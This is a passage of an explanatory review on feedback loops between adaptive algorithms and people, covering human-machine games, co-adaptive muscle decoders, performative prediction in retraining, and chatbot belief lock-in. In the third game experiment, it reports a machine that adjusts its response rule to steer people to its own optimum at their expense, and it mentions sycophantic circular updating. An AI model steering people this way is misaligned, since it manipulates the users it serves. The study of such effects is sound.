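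The bar is misleading when the machine adapts slowly. Suppose both sides start at 0.2, where the person's cost is 0.080. If the person moves to −0.07 before the machine responds, the cost falls to 0.044, so the move looks successful. Once the machine adapts, the cost rises to 0.108. If the person then moves to −0.16, the cost falls slightly to 0.104, then rises to 0.131 when the machine adapts again. Each move lowers the cost at first, but together the moves lead to the Nash equilibrium, where the cost is 80% higher than at the start.

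Someone who always waited for the machine to catch up before judging a move would find the better position at any speed above zero. What matters is therefore the machine's speed relative to the person's patience. The paper's algebra extends easily to the cases in between. If the person judges each move when the machine has completed a fraction s of its response, both sides come to rest at

(22s − 10)/(50 + 10s)

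The next table applies this formula to a person who waits half a second. It assumes that the machine updates 60 times a second, the rate at which the experiment recorded data. The values in the table are calculated, not measured.

| Speed α | Response completed after half a second | Resting position | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.20 | 0.144 |
| 0.003 | 9% | −0.16 | 0.132 |
| 0.01 | 26% | −0.08 | 0.112 |
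| 0.03 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.088 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.19 | 0.080 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.080 |

A person who waited five seconds would do about as well against a machine with α = 0.003 as a person who waits half a second does against a machine that adapts ten times as fast.

For every s, the formula gives exactly one resting position, which moves continuously as s changes. By the definitions used so far, this is a gradual response without a tipping point. The experimental results also appear graded, with people's positions shifting from one equilibrium towards the other as the machine got faster. But most of the speeds were about a factor of three apart and only 20 people took part, so it would be hard to distinguish a small jump from a steep slope. In the slowest condition, the machine wasn't learning because the researchers had fixed it at its Nash value, so that result mainly shows that people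 can find the position where the bar is lowest.

The shift shows that people must have been taking the machine's response into account, whether or not they knew it. If they had also used simple gradient descent, they would have adjusted h as if m were fixed. They would then have stopped only where h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0, while the machine stops only where m − h = 0. Both conditions hold only at the Nash equilibrium. The learning rates multiply these expressions, which are both zero there, so changing the machine's speed could not have moved the resting point.

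In a research poster, Isa (2024) describes a simulated person who learns by estimating the gradient from several trial points. The simulated person also shifted from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine adapted faster, even though the person controlled 64 numbers and the machine controlled 128. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) tested different machine adaptation speeds with 30 real people and included games in which one side controlled two numbers.

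When both players are people, there may be no leader. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people played physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, and most of the games ended at Nash solutions. When one person played both sides, using both hands, the solutions were cooperative.

### Learning how to respond

In the other two experiments of Chasnov and colleagues, the machine learned a policy, a rule for responding to the person. Within each 20-second trial it set m to L times h, sometimes adding a small constant, and it adjusted L between pairs of trials. L started at 1, where the machine copies the person exactly, like the fastest machine above.

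In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it by adding a constant to its action in one trial of each pair and measuring how far the person moved. It then switched to the L that would minimise its own cost if people kept responding that way. In theory, a person facing L = 1 moves 0.2 units in the opposite direction for every unit of total change in the machine's action. The best L for the machine is then about 1.17, but a person facing that rule moves 0.35 units instead of 0.2, so the machine's estimate is no longer accurate.

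The process settles at the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side's expectation about the other's response is correct. At this point L is about 1.35 and the person's response is about −0.54. The machine's cost more than doubles along the way, from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine estimates the person's response well, but at each step it treats that response as fixed, even though changing its own rule will alter it. After ten rounds with real participants, both sides' policies had shifted significantly towards this equilibrium, but the shift in their actions was not statistically significant.

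In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different values of L, compared its own costs, and moved L in the direction of the lower cost, without estimating people's responses. This worked much better for the machine. Any rule of the form m = L · h limits the person to a line of combinations of h and m, and all these lines pass through the machine's optimum at (0, 0). The person picks the point on the line where the bar is smallest. With L = 1 that point is at h = 0.2, but with L = 5/11 it is at h = 0, so the machine can bring people to its own optimum by setting m to slightly less than half of h.

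After ten rounds, the machine's costs were statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, although L had not quite reached the predicted value. People still chose the position on the line that gave them the smallest bar. The line had changed, though the screen looked the same. In theory, their cost rose by a fifth, from 0.080 to 0.096. The machine did this using only their movements, without access to their cost function.

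How fast the machine adapts is therefore not enough to predict who gains. Copying people quickly helps them, while adjusting how closely to copy them can help the machine at their expense. (Even so, people at the machine's optimum are better off than at the Nash equilibrium, where their cost is 0.144. A machine that exploits them a little by responding can still be better for them than one that doesn't respond.)

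A machine that only watches people's actions can also help them. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) asked people to keep a circle small. This time the machine also aimed to make the circle as small as possible, without knowing what determined its size. The machine first holds its action fixed and records the action the person settles on. Then it lets its action change with the person's and records where both settle. In theory, the remaining error in the machine's action halves with every round after the first.

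The researchers started the machine from eight different wrong estimates, with ten people for each, and the estimates consistently converged on the person's optimum. They also converged in three further groups of 20, in which the person, the machine or both had two numbers to control. These groups partly address the objection that the earlier results come from one-dimensional games. But two dimensions were already harder for people, and the researchers lengthened the trials from 10 to 25 seconds when participants had to move in both directions.

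A bigger limitation is that the experimenters chose what people should minimise and showed it on the screen. People using a real assistant have several goals, may not be sure how to weigh them, and see no bar showing how well they are doing. Isa and colleagues point out that when a person's cost function is unknown, researchers also have no baseline for judging the machine.

### Decoders that learn along with their users

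Some commercial wristbands already let people control electronic devices with subtle finger movements, as Gillam (2026) notes in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*. They rely on a decoder, software that translates electrical signals from the muscles into commands. If the decoder keeps learning while somebody uses it, the user has to learn controls that are changing.

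In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) tested slow and fast adaptation with 14 people who used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. Electrodes recorded 64 channels of muscle activity, which a decoder translated into cursor movement. About every 20 seconds, the software calculated which decoder would have worked best on the latest data and moved the current one towards it, by a quarter of the way for slow adaptation and three quarters for fast. Each person completed 16 five-minute trials. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

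The fast decoder made people worse at following the target than the slow one did, and they improved less during a trial. According to the study's estimates, they also adapted their muscle use less. Madduri suggests that the decoder may have changed too quickly for them to keep up.

This is compatible with the result from the game with the bar, where people did best against the fastest machine, because that machine always followed the same rule. A higher speed only meant that it carried out the rule sooner. A decoder update changes the rule itself, so the same muscle contraction moves the cursor differently. People can benefit from a quick response they can rely on and still do worse if they have to relearn every 20 seconds what their actions do. Retraining a predictor or a language model also changes the rule, so the decoder may be the better comparison for those cases.

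It is less clear whether control breaks down suddenly at a particular speed. In pilot tests, Madduri also tried a decoder that moved halfway. Only the fastest of the three decoders hurt control, and the other two didn't differ significantly. This could reflect either a threshold between one half and three quarters or a decline that only gets steeper in that range.

Madduri's mathematical model does have a threshold. In a simplified case, the decoder settles only if its learning rate, α, is below 1, because each update multiplies a small gap between the decoder and its steady state by 1 − 2α. At α = 0.25 the gap halves. At 0.9 the decoder overshoots and ends up on the other side, at 0.8 times the original distance. At 1.1 each overshoot is 1.2 times the previous gap, so the decoder swings ever more widely. The same limit applies to the user's learning rate. The experiment didn't test this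 limit directly, because its decoder always stopped short of the calculated optimum.

The model also has two mirror-image steady states, so the initial decoder could determine which one the loop settles into. But in the experiment, two different sets of initial decoders made no significant difference to performance and had at most a subtle effect on the final combination of decoder and muscle use. Perhaps people have habits that the model leaves out, such as expecting the cursor to go right when they move their wrist to the right.

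Another setting, the penalty on the decoder for amplifying muscle signals, affected how the work was divided between the person and the decoder. When the researchers raised the penalty, people compensated with more effort and followed the target equally well. When they lowered it, some participants relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, while others put in the same effort and moved it faster. An evaluation that measured only tracking error would have missed these differences.

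Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, raises a technical objection to the finding that people changed less with the fast decoder. Madduri estimated each person's strategy by relating muscle activity to the positions and movements of the target and cursor. But a new decoder also changes where the cursor goes, and therefore which situations the person has to respond to, so the estimated strategy can change even if the person does nothing differently. Waggoner also constructs two users, one who changes and one who doesn't, for whom the method gives identical estimates.

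The objection weakens the explanation for the tracking errors, because the data can't show how much of the change came from the person. It doesn't affect the errors themselves, which the researchers measured directly. Waggoner suggests running longer experiments with fewer decoder restarts, and adding random variations to the decoder to help separate people's responses from the effects of the loop.

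Longer experiments would be useful for other reasons too. The people who played with the bar spent 10 to 14 minutes on the whole experiment, and those in the second and third experiments had only 20 seconds to respond to each new rule. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot-assistance experiment with 20 people, in which the robot's estimates of what a typical participant was trying to minimise took about 20 seconds to stabilise. Much longer sessions are possible. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a six-hour experiment in which ten people and a decoder of brain signals adapted to each other and accuracy improved by about 20%, but it reports no comparison of learning speeds.

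The best speed may also change as people learn. *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system* found that weak corrections by the machine led to small final errors but slow and incomplete adaptation. Stronger corrections sped up adaptation but amplified noise, so the researchers tried varying the strength over time to combine the advantages of both. Madduri considers it an open question whether a decoder should speed up or slow down as its user improves. Speeding up might produce a better decoder sooner, while slowing down would give the user time to master the current one.

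## Retraining a predictor on the people it affects

Madduri's decoder learned from one person at a time, but a bank retrains its lending model on data from thousands of people, and the previous model may have changed how all of them behave. If applicants find out that the model lowers their scores for having open credit lines, many will close some before they apply. The bank then retrains on the next year's data, which reflect that change, and applicants adjust to the new model too.

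Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described such loops mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a model predicts crime in a neighbourhood and the police send more patrols there, the patrols may deter the crime. Economists had worried about this much earlier, but according to a 2023 overview whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, machine learning theory assumed until recently that a model's predictions have no effect on the data.

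### When retraining settles

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weight on open credit lines. When the bank uses a model with parameters θ, people respond to it, so the data they produce depend on θ. The bank finds the parameters with the lowest average error on those data, deploys them, collects new data and repeats. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that people produce in response to it. Retraining leaves such a model unchanged, so it is a steady state of the loop.

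A stable model may not be the best one the bank could choose. The performatively optimal model has the lowest error after people have reacted to it, and finding it requires anticipating their reaction. The stable and optimal models differ in the same way as the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria in the game with the bar. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models are close if people respond only weakly.

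Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, measures how strongly people respond. If the parameters change by one unit, people's data move by at most ε on average.
- β measures how strongly the slope of the error reacts to changes in the data or the parameters. (The slope tells the training procedure which way to adjust the model, and by how much.)
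- γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point. With a high γ, the error looks like a narrow bowl, and with a low γ like a shallow dish. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor γ in the definition of patience.)

Repeated retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

If two banks' models differ by a distance d, their applicants' data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the error at any given setting of the parameters by at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ for every unit the parameters move, the two banks' best new models are at most βεd/γ apart. If βε/γ is below 1, the gap shrinks every time both banks retrain. A bank with a stable model keeps it, so the other bank's model must move towards it. There can't be a second stable model, because retraining would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both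 unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that this limit cannot be raised without further assumptions. For any ε at or above γ/β, some loop with those constants never settles. Many other loops may still settle, because the limit is derived by assuming the worst case at each step.

### A simulated bank

Perdomo and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. The model predicted default from ten features. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their credit they used and how many open credit lines and property loans they had. These changes made applicants look safer but did not affect whether they would repay.

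Each simulated applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a penalty for changing their features. The penalty was the squared size of the change divided by 2ε, so the applicant's best choice was to move each changeable feature by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered the prediction. A higher sensitivity ε therefore meant a smaller penalty for gaming the model with the same change.

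The researchers ran the simulation with ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. In a version with only two features, both changeable, retraining settled close to the optimal model at ε = 25, but the model kept oscillating at ε = 100. Adjusting the model by one small step each round, instead of retraining it fully, was slower but also converged for small values and diverged for large ones.

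These values are far above the limit up to which the theorem guarantees convergence. The researchers set γ to 1,000 divided by the number of people, or about 0.054. With ten features scaled to the same variance, β is at least about 2.5, so the limit for ε is at most about 0.02. The simulated bank still settled when ε was 1. An ε above γ/β is therefore weak evidence that a particular loop is unstable. The loop may have a tipping point, but finding it would require studying the loop itself.

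The problem might not cause a drop in accuracy either. At ε = 80, the model's accuracy stayed close to 70% from one retraining to the next.

### The simplest loop

For some loops, the theorem gives the exact tipping point. Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes a day its average visitor will spend on gardening videos, and shows them more prominently when the prediction is higher. The average visitor watches for 1 minute regardless of the prediction, plus ε minutes for every minute predicted. If the site predicts θ minutes, the average is 1 + εθ, and retraining makes that average the next prediction.

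If the site measures error as half the squared difference between prediction and outcome, β and γ both equal 1, so the loop settles for any non-negative ε below 1. It settles where θ = 1 + εθ, which gives θ = 1/(1 − ε). Each retraining multiplies the distance between θ and that value by exactly ε.

| Sensitivity ε | Resting point (minutes) | Retrainings to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
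| 0.80 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |

Raising ε from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the time people end up spending on gardening videos. If ε is measured as 0.90, give or take 0.05, the resting point could be anywhere between 7 and 20 minutes. A trial that covers only a few retrainings would be too short to settle this, because the predictions approach the resting point slowly. If ε is 0.95 and the site starts by predicting 1 minute, then after ten retrainings it predicts only 8.6 minutes.

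The feedback barely matters when sensitivity is very low. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) includes simulations of a similar loop, which also settles when ε is below 1. When ε was 0.01 or 0.05, the retrained model quickly became almost indistinguishable from the stable one.

At ε = 1, the prediction rises by a minute with every retraining, indefinitely. Above 1, the formula gives an unstable steady state at a negative number of minutes (−20 at ε = 1.05), where the site can't settle because nobody can watch for less than zero minutes. With ε = 1.05, a prediction that starts at 20 minutes passes 100 after 23 retrainings and keeps accelerating.

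People have other things to do, so suppose they never watch for more than 100 minutes. The resting point then climbs from 20 minutes at ε = 0.95 to 100 at ε = 0.99, and stays at 100 for any higher ε. It never jumps, even at ε = 1, and it comes back down if ε does. By the definitions used here, this more realistic loop has no tipping point, because its response to ε is gradual, though very steep.

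With many parameters, a stable model can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) writes ρ for the ratio βε/γ and notes that, as ρ approaches 1 from below, the number of retrainings needed grows roughly like 1/(1 − ρ). Just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is, in the worst case, as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games. Computer scientists don't expect an efficient method for finding those equilibria, so no method, including retraining, is likely to solve every such problem efficiently. Some problems are still easy to solve, such as the video site's steady state, which takes one line of algebra.

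### Updating too far at once

People on the video site move towards the prediction, but in other settings people often move away from it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a route that becomes congested because an app recommends it as the fastest and so many drivers take it. In such loops, the speed of adaptation alone can determine whether predictions settle.

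Suppose a navigation app forecasts how many drivers will take a shortcut. If it forecasts none, 1,000 drivers take it, and for every 100 it forecasts, 150 stay away. With drivers counted in thousands, this is the same formula as before, 1 + εθ, with ε = −1.5. The resting point is 1/2.5 = 0.4, or 400 drivers, because a forecast of 400 keeps 600 of the 1,000 away, leaving 400.

Full retraining never gets there. It multiplies the gap by −1.5, so each forecast lands on the other side of 400 and further away. Suppose instead that the app moves only a fraction η of the way from its old forecast to the latest count. Each update then multiplies the gap by

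1 − η(1 − ε) = 1 − 2.5η

which lies between −1 and 1 only if η is below 0.8. The table starts each run at a forecast of 500.

| Update | η = 0.40 | η = 0.75 | η = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 400 | 313 | 288 |
| 2 | 400 | 477 | 527 |
| 3 | 400 | 333 | 258 |
| 4 | 400 | 459 | 560 |
| 10 | 400 | 426 | 725 |

At η = 0.40, the app reaches the right forecast in one update. At η = 0.75, it overshoots by less with each update, while at η = 0.85 it overshoots by more. The drivers and their habits are the same in all three cases.

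The swings can't grow forever, since the number of drivers can't fall below zero. But unlike the limit on viewing time, this limit doesn't remove the tipping point. At η = 0.79, the forecasts settle at 400. At 0.81, successive forecasts grow further apart for about 40 updates, then alternate between roughly 129 and 678 indefinitely. These large swings appear as soon as η passes 0.8 and die out if the app goes back to 0.79, so this is a tipping point without hysteresis.

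Slower updating doesn't help with every kind of instability. On the video site with ε = 1.05, each update multiplies the gap by 1 + 0.05η, so the gap grows however small η is, and a smaller η only slows the growth. With ε between 0 and 1, even full retraining settles, and slower updates just take longer. To tell whether it is retraining too aggressively, a company therefore needs to know whether people follow its predictions or move against them.

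*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) draws a similar distinction for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes and account for their own influence on them. These models' side effects on the population are a concern if people move towards the predictions, or if people move strongly against them and the model updates rapidly.

Training on older data as well can also reduce overshooting. If the navigation app fully retrains on an equal mix of the last two counts, the swings shrink by about 13% per round, whereas retraining on the latest count alone makes them grow by half. Mixing two counts works for any ε between −2 and 1, so it allows a stronger response from people who move against the prediction, but not from those who follow it.

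*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that using past data can make retraining converge on a wider range of problems, and tests the idea in a credit-scoring simulation. Across 500 runs of up to 50 retrainings each, longer windows of past data led to smaller oscillations. They sometimes gave a higher error before the model settled, but all the methods reached roughly the same stable model.

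All of these results assume that people respond smoothly, so that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this assumption often fails when somebody applies a cut-off to a prediction, and that retraining can then quickly become unstable.

Suppose a school gives extra help to a group of pupils if their predicted risk of dropping out is above 50%, and that help cuts their dropout rate from 70% to 20%. A model trained on pupils who got no help predicts 70%, so the school helps the next group. A model trained on that group predicts 20%, so the school stops helping. If the school fully retrains the model on each new group, the prediction is wrong every time and the loop has no steady state.

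If the model instead moves only a tenth of the way at each update, its prediction hovers around 50%, which is neither the true risk for pupils who get help nor the true risk for those who don't. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls such predictions "self-negating" and looks for prediction rules that stay accurate after people react to them.

### Several learners predicting the same thing

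Several navigation apps may make forecasts that affect the same drivers. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study what happens when several learners predict an outcome that they all influence. Their motivating example is a market in which hedge funds predict prices and then move those prices by trading on their predictions.

In their model, each fund predicts a price from the same economic indicators. It divides its weight between them, say 70% on one and 30% on the other, and after each round shifts some weight towards whichever would have reduced its error. The learning rate η determines how large these shifts are. The price moves against the predictions, and each fund has a fixed influence on it, which might represent the fund's capital. The sum of these influences is the collective influence, L.

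Piliouras and Yu prove that funds with fixed influences converge to the stable point if all their learning rates are low enough. This requires that no indicator is redundant, that every fund starts with some trust in each indicator, and that the ratio between any two funds' learning rates stays below a fixed limit. The proof also assumes that the steady states are separate points and that the stable point meets a mild condition.

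The second result fixes the learning rate instead. With two indicators that aren't too closely related and a common learning rate, the system is always chaotic above some level of collective influence, however low the learning rate is. Piliouras and Yu call this level a "carrying capacity", since a market may exceed it simply because more funds join.

Their simulation reduces to a single number, p, the share of trust that every fund puts in the first indicator. The stable point is p = 0.7, and each round follows the rule

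p(next) = p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(α(p − 0.7))), with α = 20η(1 + L)

With L = 14 and η = 0.05, α is 15, and p fluctuated chaotically over the 100 plotted rounds, even when the funds learned only from noisy estimates. At lower learning rates, p converged to 0.7.

Close to 0.7, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.21α, so the steady state is stable only if α is below about 9.5. With L = 14, the learning rate must therefore be below about 0.032. If η stays at 0.05 and each fund has an influence of 1, eight funds can settle, but adding a ninth makes the market unstable even if the original eight trade no more aggressively than before.

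At α = 15, when p is near the steady state, it crosses to the other side each round and its distance from the steady state grows by a factor of about 2.2. The navigation app overshoots in the same way. But p has to stay between 0 and 1, and the rule turns p back before it reaches either limit, which in this case produces chaos instead of ever wider swings.

In a chaotic system, long-run prediction is practically impossible because small differences keep growing. If one run starts at p = 0.200 and another at 0.201, they are 0.013 apart after ten rounds, but after 21 rounds one is at about 0.68 and the other at about 0.30. By then, the first run is almost useless for predicting the second, even though the rule contains no randomness.

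The theorem is somewhat weaker than the word "chaos" suggests. It guarantees an infinite set of starting points such that runs from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. This set could be so small that a randomly chosen starting point would almost never be in it, so the simulations are important evidence that ordinary starting points can behave this way too. The proof also assumes that all the funds start with the same model and learn at the same rate, but funds with different models might partly cancel out each other's mistakes.

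It is also unclear whether any real group of learners has a total influence near 14, which would mean that the price falls by 14 dollars when all the funds raise their prediction by one dollar. A single fund with that much influence would cause the same chaos, so competition matters here only because it increases the total influence.

### How strongly real people respond

However, real people may respond so weakly to predictions that the thresholds never matter. If visitors to the video site watched only 0.1 extra minutes per predicted minute, the resting point would be 1.11 minutes instead of 1, and the loop would get close to it after one or two retrainings. One could safely ignore the feedback in such a loop for most purposes.

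To settle the question for a particular loop, researchers would need to try several models on real people, including some that are probably worse, wait for people to adjust to each one, and record how their data change. A bank, for example, would have to make bad loans and turn down good customers to find out how applicants react.

Even a bank willing to do this would see its data change for other reasons. In a recession, more people default regardless of the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies cases where the model causes part of the change in the data and outside events cause the rest, using a simulation based on a credit dataset with 17 features. A bank that only compared the data before and after introducing a new model would attribute all of the change to the model.

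Researchers have come closest to measuring the effect in search engines, where they can rearrange results at random. *Performative Power* (2022) defines performative power as how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithm, and applies the idea to earlier estimates of how a search advertisement's position affects clicks. People clicked on advertisements in the second slot 2.3% of the time, and the top slot added about half a percentage point, an increase of 21%. In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt ran their own randomised experiment, using a browser extension that rearranged people's search results to measure how far a search engine can steer web traffic.

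These studies show how much clicks depend on the ranking, but calculating something like ε would also require knowing how much the ranking depends on clicks.

Moderate effects can still be enough to produce two outcomes when the system ranks things. Suppose a search engine puts whichever of two advertisements got the higher click rate last month in the top slot, without correcting for position. If the top slot multiplies clicks by 1.21, an advertisement that people like 15% more than its rival will stay in second place for ever if it starts there, because its rival's position is worth more than its quality. If it starts on top, it stays on top. The ranking therefore has two stable states, although the effect of position is only 21%. (A search engine can avoid this by correcting for position or occasionally swapping the advertisements.)

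Measuring one company's influence can also make retraining look safer than it is if others use similar models. Suppose ten video sites share visitors, and each site's prediction adds 0.1 minutes of viewing per predicted minute. A site that changed its own prediction while the others kept theirs fixed would measure an ε of 0.1, far below the limit. But if all ten retrain on these visitors and make the same prediction, their influences add up to 1, and the predictions rise by a minute every round.

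## A language model that learns from beliefs it has shaped

Small influences can also add up when people ask a chatbot what is true. A company trains the chatbot on what people write. People adopt some of its answers as their own opinions, and the company trains the next version on what they write afterwards. Somebody who checks an opinion against that version may take its agreement as confirmation, although the chatbot learned the opinion partly from people like them.

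Companies may make this loop more direct. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a way to train models on users' follow-up messages in real conversations. In a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn retried an earlier request with some feedback added.

Two theoretical models of this loop each contain a threshold. The threshold in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is in how much the users and the chatbot trust each other, while the one in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is in how fast the system updates.

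### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 people want to know the constant temperature of a lake. Every day each of them takes one reading with an imperfect thermometer and asks a chatbot. A person's belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which is how sure they are. If one reading has a precision of 1, 30 independent readings together have a precision of 30.

Under Bayes' theorem, people should combine such beliefs by weighting each estimate by its precision and adding the precisions. Someone with 30 readings who hears from a friend with 10 should give their own estimate three times the weight of the friend's and end up with a precision of 40. This is correct as long as the friend took different readings.

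In Qiu and colleagues' model, the chatbot combines the users' beliefs in this way, and each user combines the chatbot's belief with their own readings. The chatbot multiplies each user's precision by a trust factor λ₁, and each user multiplies the chatbot's precision by a trust factor λ₂. A trust of 0.1 means counting ten claimed readings as one.

The users' one mistake is to assume that the chatbot's belief doesn't depend on theirs. They tell the chatbot their overall belief, which already includes what it told them before, and it counts all of that belief as new evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) calls a similar update "circular" when a chatbot picks examples to fit a single user's guess.

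Let N be the number of users plus the chatbot, so there are N − 1 users. Each time evidence travels from the users to the chatbot and back, its weight changes by a factor of

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

which is the gain of this loop. If the gain is 0.9, a day's 100 readings come back to each user with the weight of 0.9 readings. Nearly all of that is real news from other people. But the users then report beliefs that include this news, so it comes back a second time with a weight of 0.81, then 0.73, and so on. Together with the user's own reading, the total approaches 10, so the echoes stay bounded. (The chatbot can also take readings, which these figures leave out.)

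If the gain is 1.1, the echoes have weights of 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on, without limit. The users' own readings still accumulate at one per day, but the echoes grow exponentially and soon outweigh them. The earliest readings count the most because they have made the most round trips.

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief converges to the truth if the gain is at most 1, and that the probability of this is zero if the gain is above 1. They also simulated 15 runs at each of three values of the gain. At 0.9, the collective belief converged to the truth. At 1.0, it still moved towards the truth, but the group was overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

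With 100 users and both trust values at 0.1, the gain is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This is the threshold, where the group still learns the truth. If both trust values rise to 0.11, the gain becomes 1.21 and the group locks in an error. Adding one user at the original trust values also locks in an error, because the gain is then 1.01.

### How wrong the group ends up

The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, but the model's equations do. When the gain is above 1, the final consensus is only as accurate as a fixed number of daily readings per person, however long people keep measuring. If evidence takes two days to make a round trip, that number is 2(g + 1)/(g − 1), where g is the gain. The table assumes 100 users and readings that are typically off by 1 degree. Its last column also assumes that every thermometer reads 1 degree too high for the first 50 days.

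| Gain | Readings per person that the consensus is worth | Typical final error (degrees) | Final error caused by a bad start (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 402 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 42 | 0.015 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.041 | 1.00 |

With unbiased thermometers, the locked-in error is too small to matter, and it grows continuously from zero at the threshold. But whether the group keeps learning changes abruptly there. Below the threshold, the influence of 50 days of bad readings eventually fades as thousands of days of good readings accumulate. At a gain of 1.1, readings from all the days after the fiftieth make up only 9% of the final consensus, and people become ever more certain of a temperature that is 0.91 degrees too high. The main danger of lock-in is therefore that it preserves whatever systematic mistakes people started with.

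Those 50 days are 25 round trips. In each round trip with a language model, people absorb its answers and write things down, and then the company trains the next version. If a round trip takes three months, 25 of them would take over six years. A gain much larger than 1.1 would shorten this a lot.

### Ways out of the loop

If some users understand the loop, they can break it for everyone by telling the chatbot only about their own readings and leaving out anything they learned from it. Only the other users then pass on echoes. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.12, the gain is 1.44. If 31 of them are careful in this way, the gain falls to 0.99 and all 100 learn the truth. The company could get the same effect by training only on what people wrote before they saw the chatbot's answer, if it can tell which texts those are.

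The model's handling of the number of users is another weak point. With a million users, the product of the two trust values would have to be below one millionth to avoid lock-in. Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that lock-in is unavoidable for any popular chatbot, because people tend to trust each member of a group less when the group is larger. In their example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

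How much this helps depends on how quickly the chatbot's trust in each user falls as the number of users grows. If that trust is 1/(N − 1), all the users together count as much as one person, and the gain equals λ₂ however many there are. The group then locks in only if users trust the chatbot more than themselves. If the chatbot's trust falls only with the square root of the number of users, the gain still grows with the population and, with λ₂ at 0.1, passes 1 at just over 100 users. Nobody has measured λ₁ for a real language model, and training may not add up people's confidence in this way.

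In the model, every user gets a fresh, independent reading every day, but evidence that arrives at a steady rate can't keep up with an echo that grows exponentially. Users in the model never rely on the chatbot instead of taking a reading, a possibility that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) examine in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Qiu and colleagues leave open how the loop would interact with fact-checking, or with abilities that a language model doesn't get from people.

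Evidence could still help by changing how much people trust the chatbot. After the bad start described above, the average of someone's 1,000 readings is only 0.05 degrees too high, with a margin of error of about 0.03, while the chatbot's answer is 0.91 degrees too high. A sensible person would start to suspect the chatbot, but users in the basic model never change how much they trust it. An extended version lets trust change slowly, but its proof of lock-in requires the gain to always stay above some fixed number greater than 1.

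If people lost trust after 100 round trips at a gain of 1.1, and the gain fell to 0.9, the old consensus would lose half of its weight in about 65 more round trips and 99% of it in about 107. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only as long as the trust does, so this tipping point has no hysteresis.

An older worry concerns a loop without people, in which AI systems learn from AI output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues for the term "model collapse", in which a model gets worse with each round of training on synthetic data until it is useless. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers this inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data. Later work is less pessimistic. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), keeping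 even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively, and *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a more realistic case in which synthetic data is added to the real data, whose share falls from 100% to 15% over six stages. However, *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, along with criticism that many catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training. Part of the disagreement is about the definition of collapse, since some researchers call a model collapsed when it is useless and others when it is merely worse than it could have been. Fresh human data is a common remedy in this literature, but in the lock-in model, human data carries the AI's earlier influence back into its training.

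### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also tried the loop with beliefs expressed in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier.

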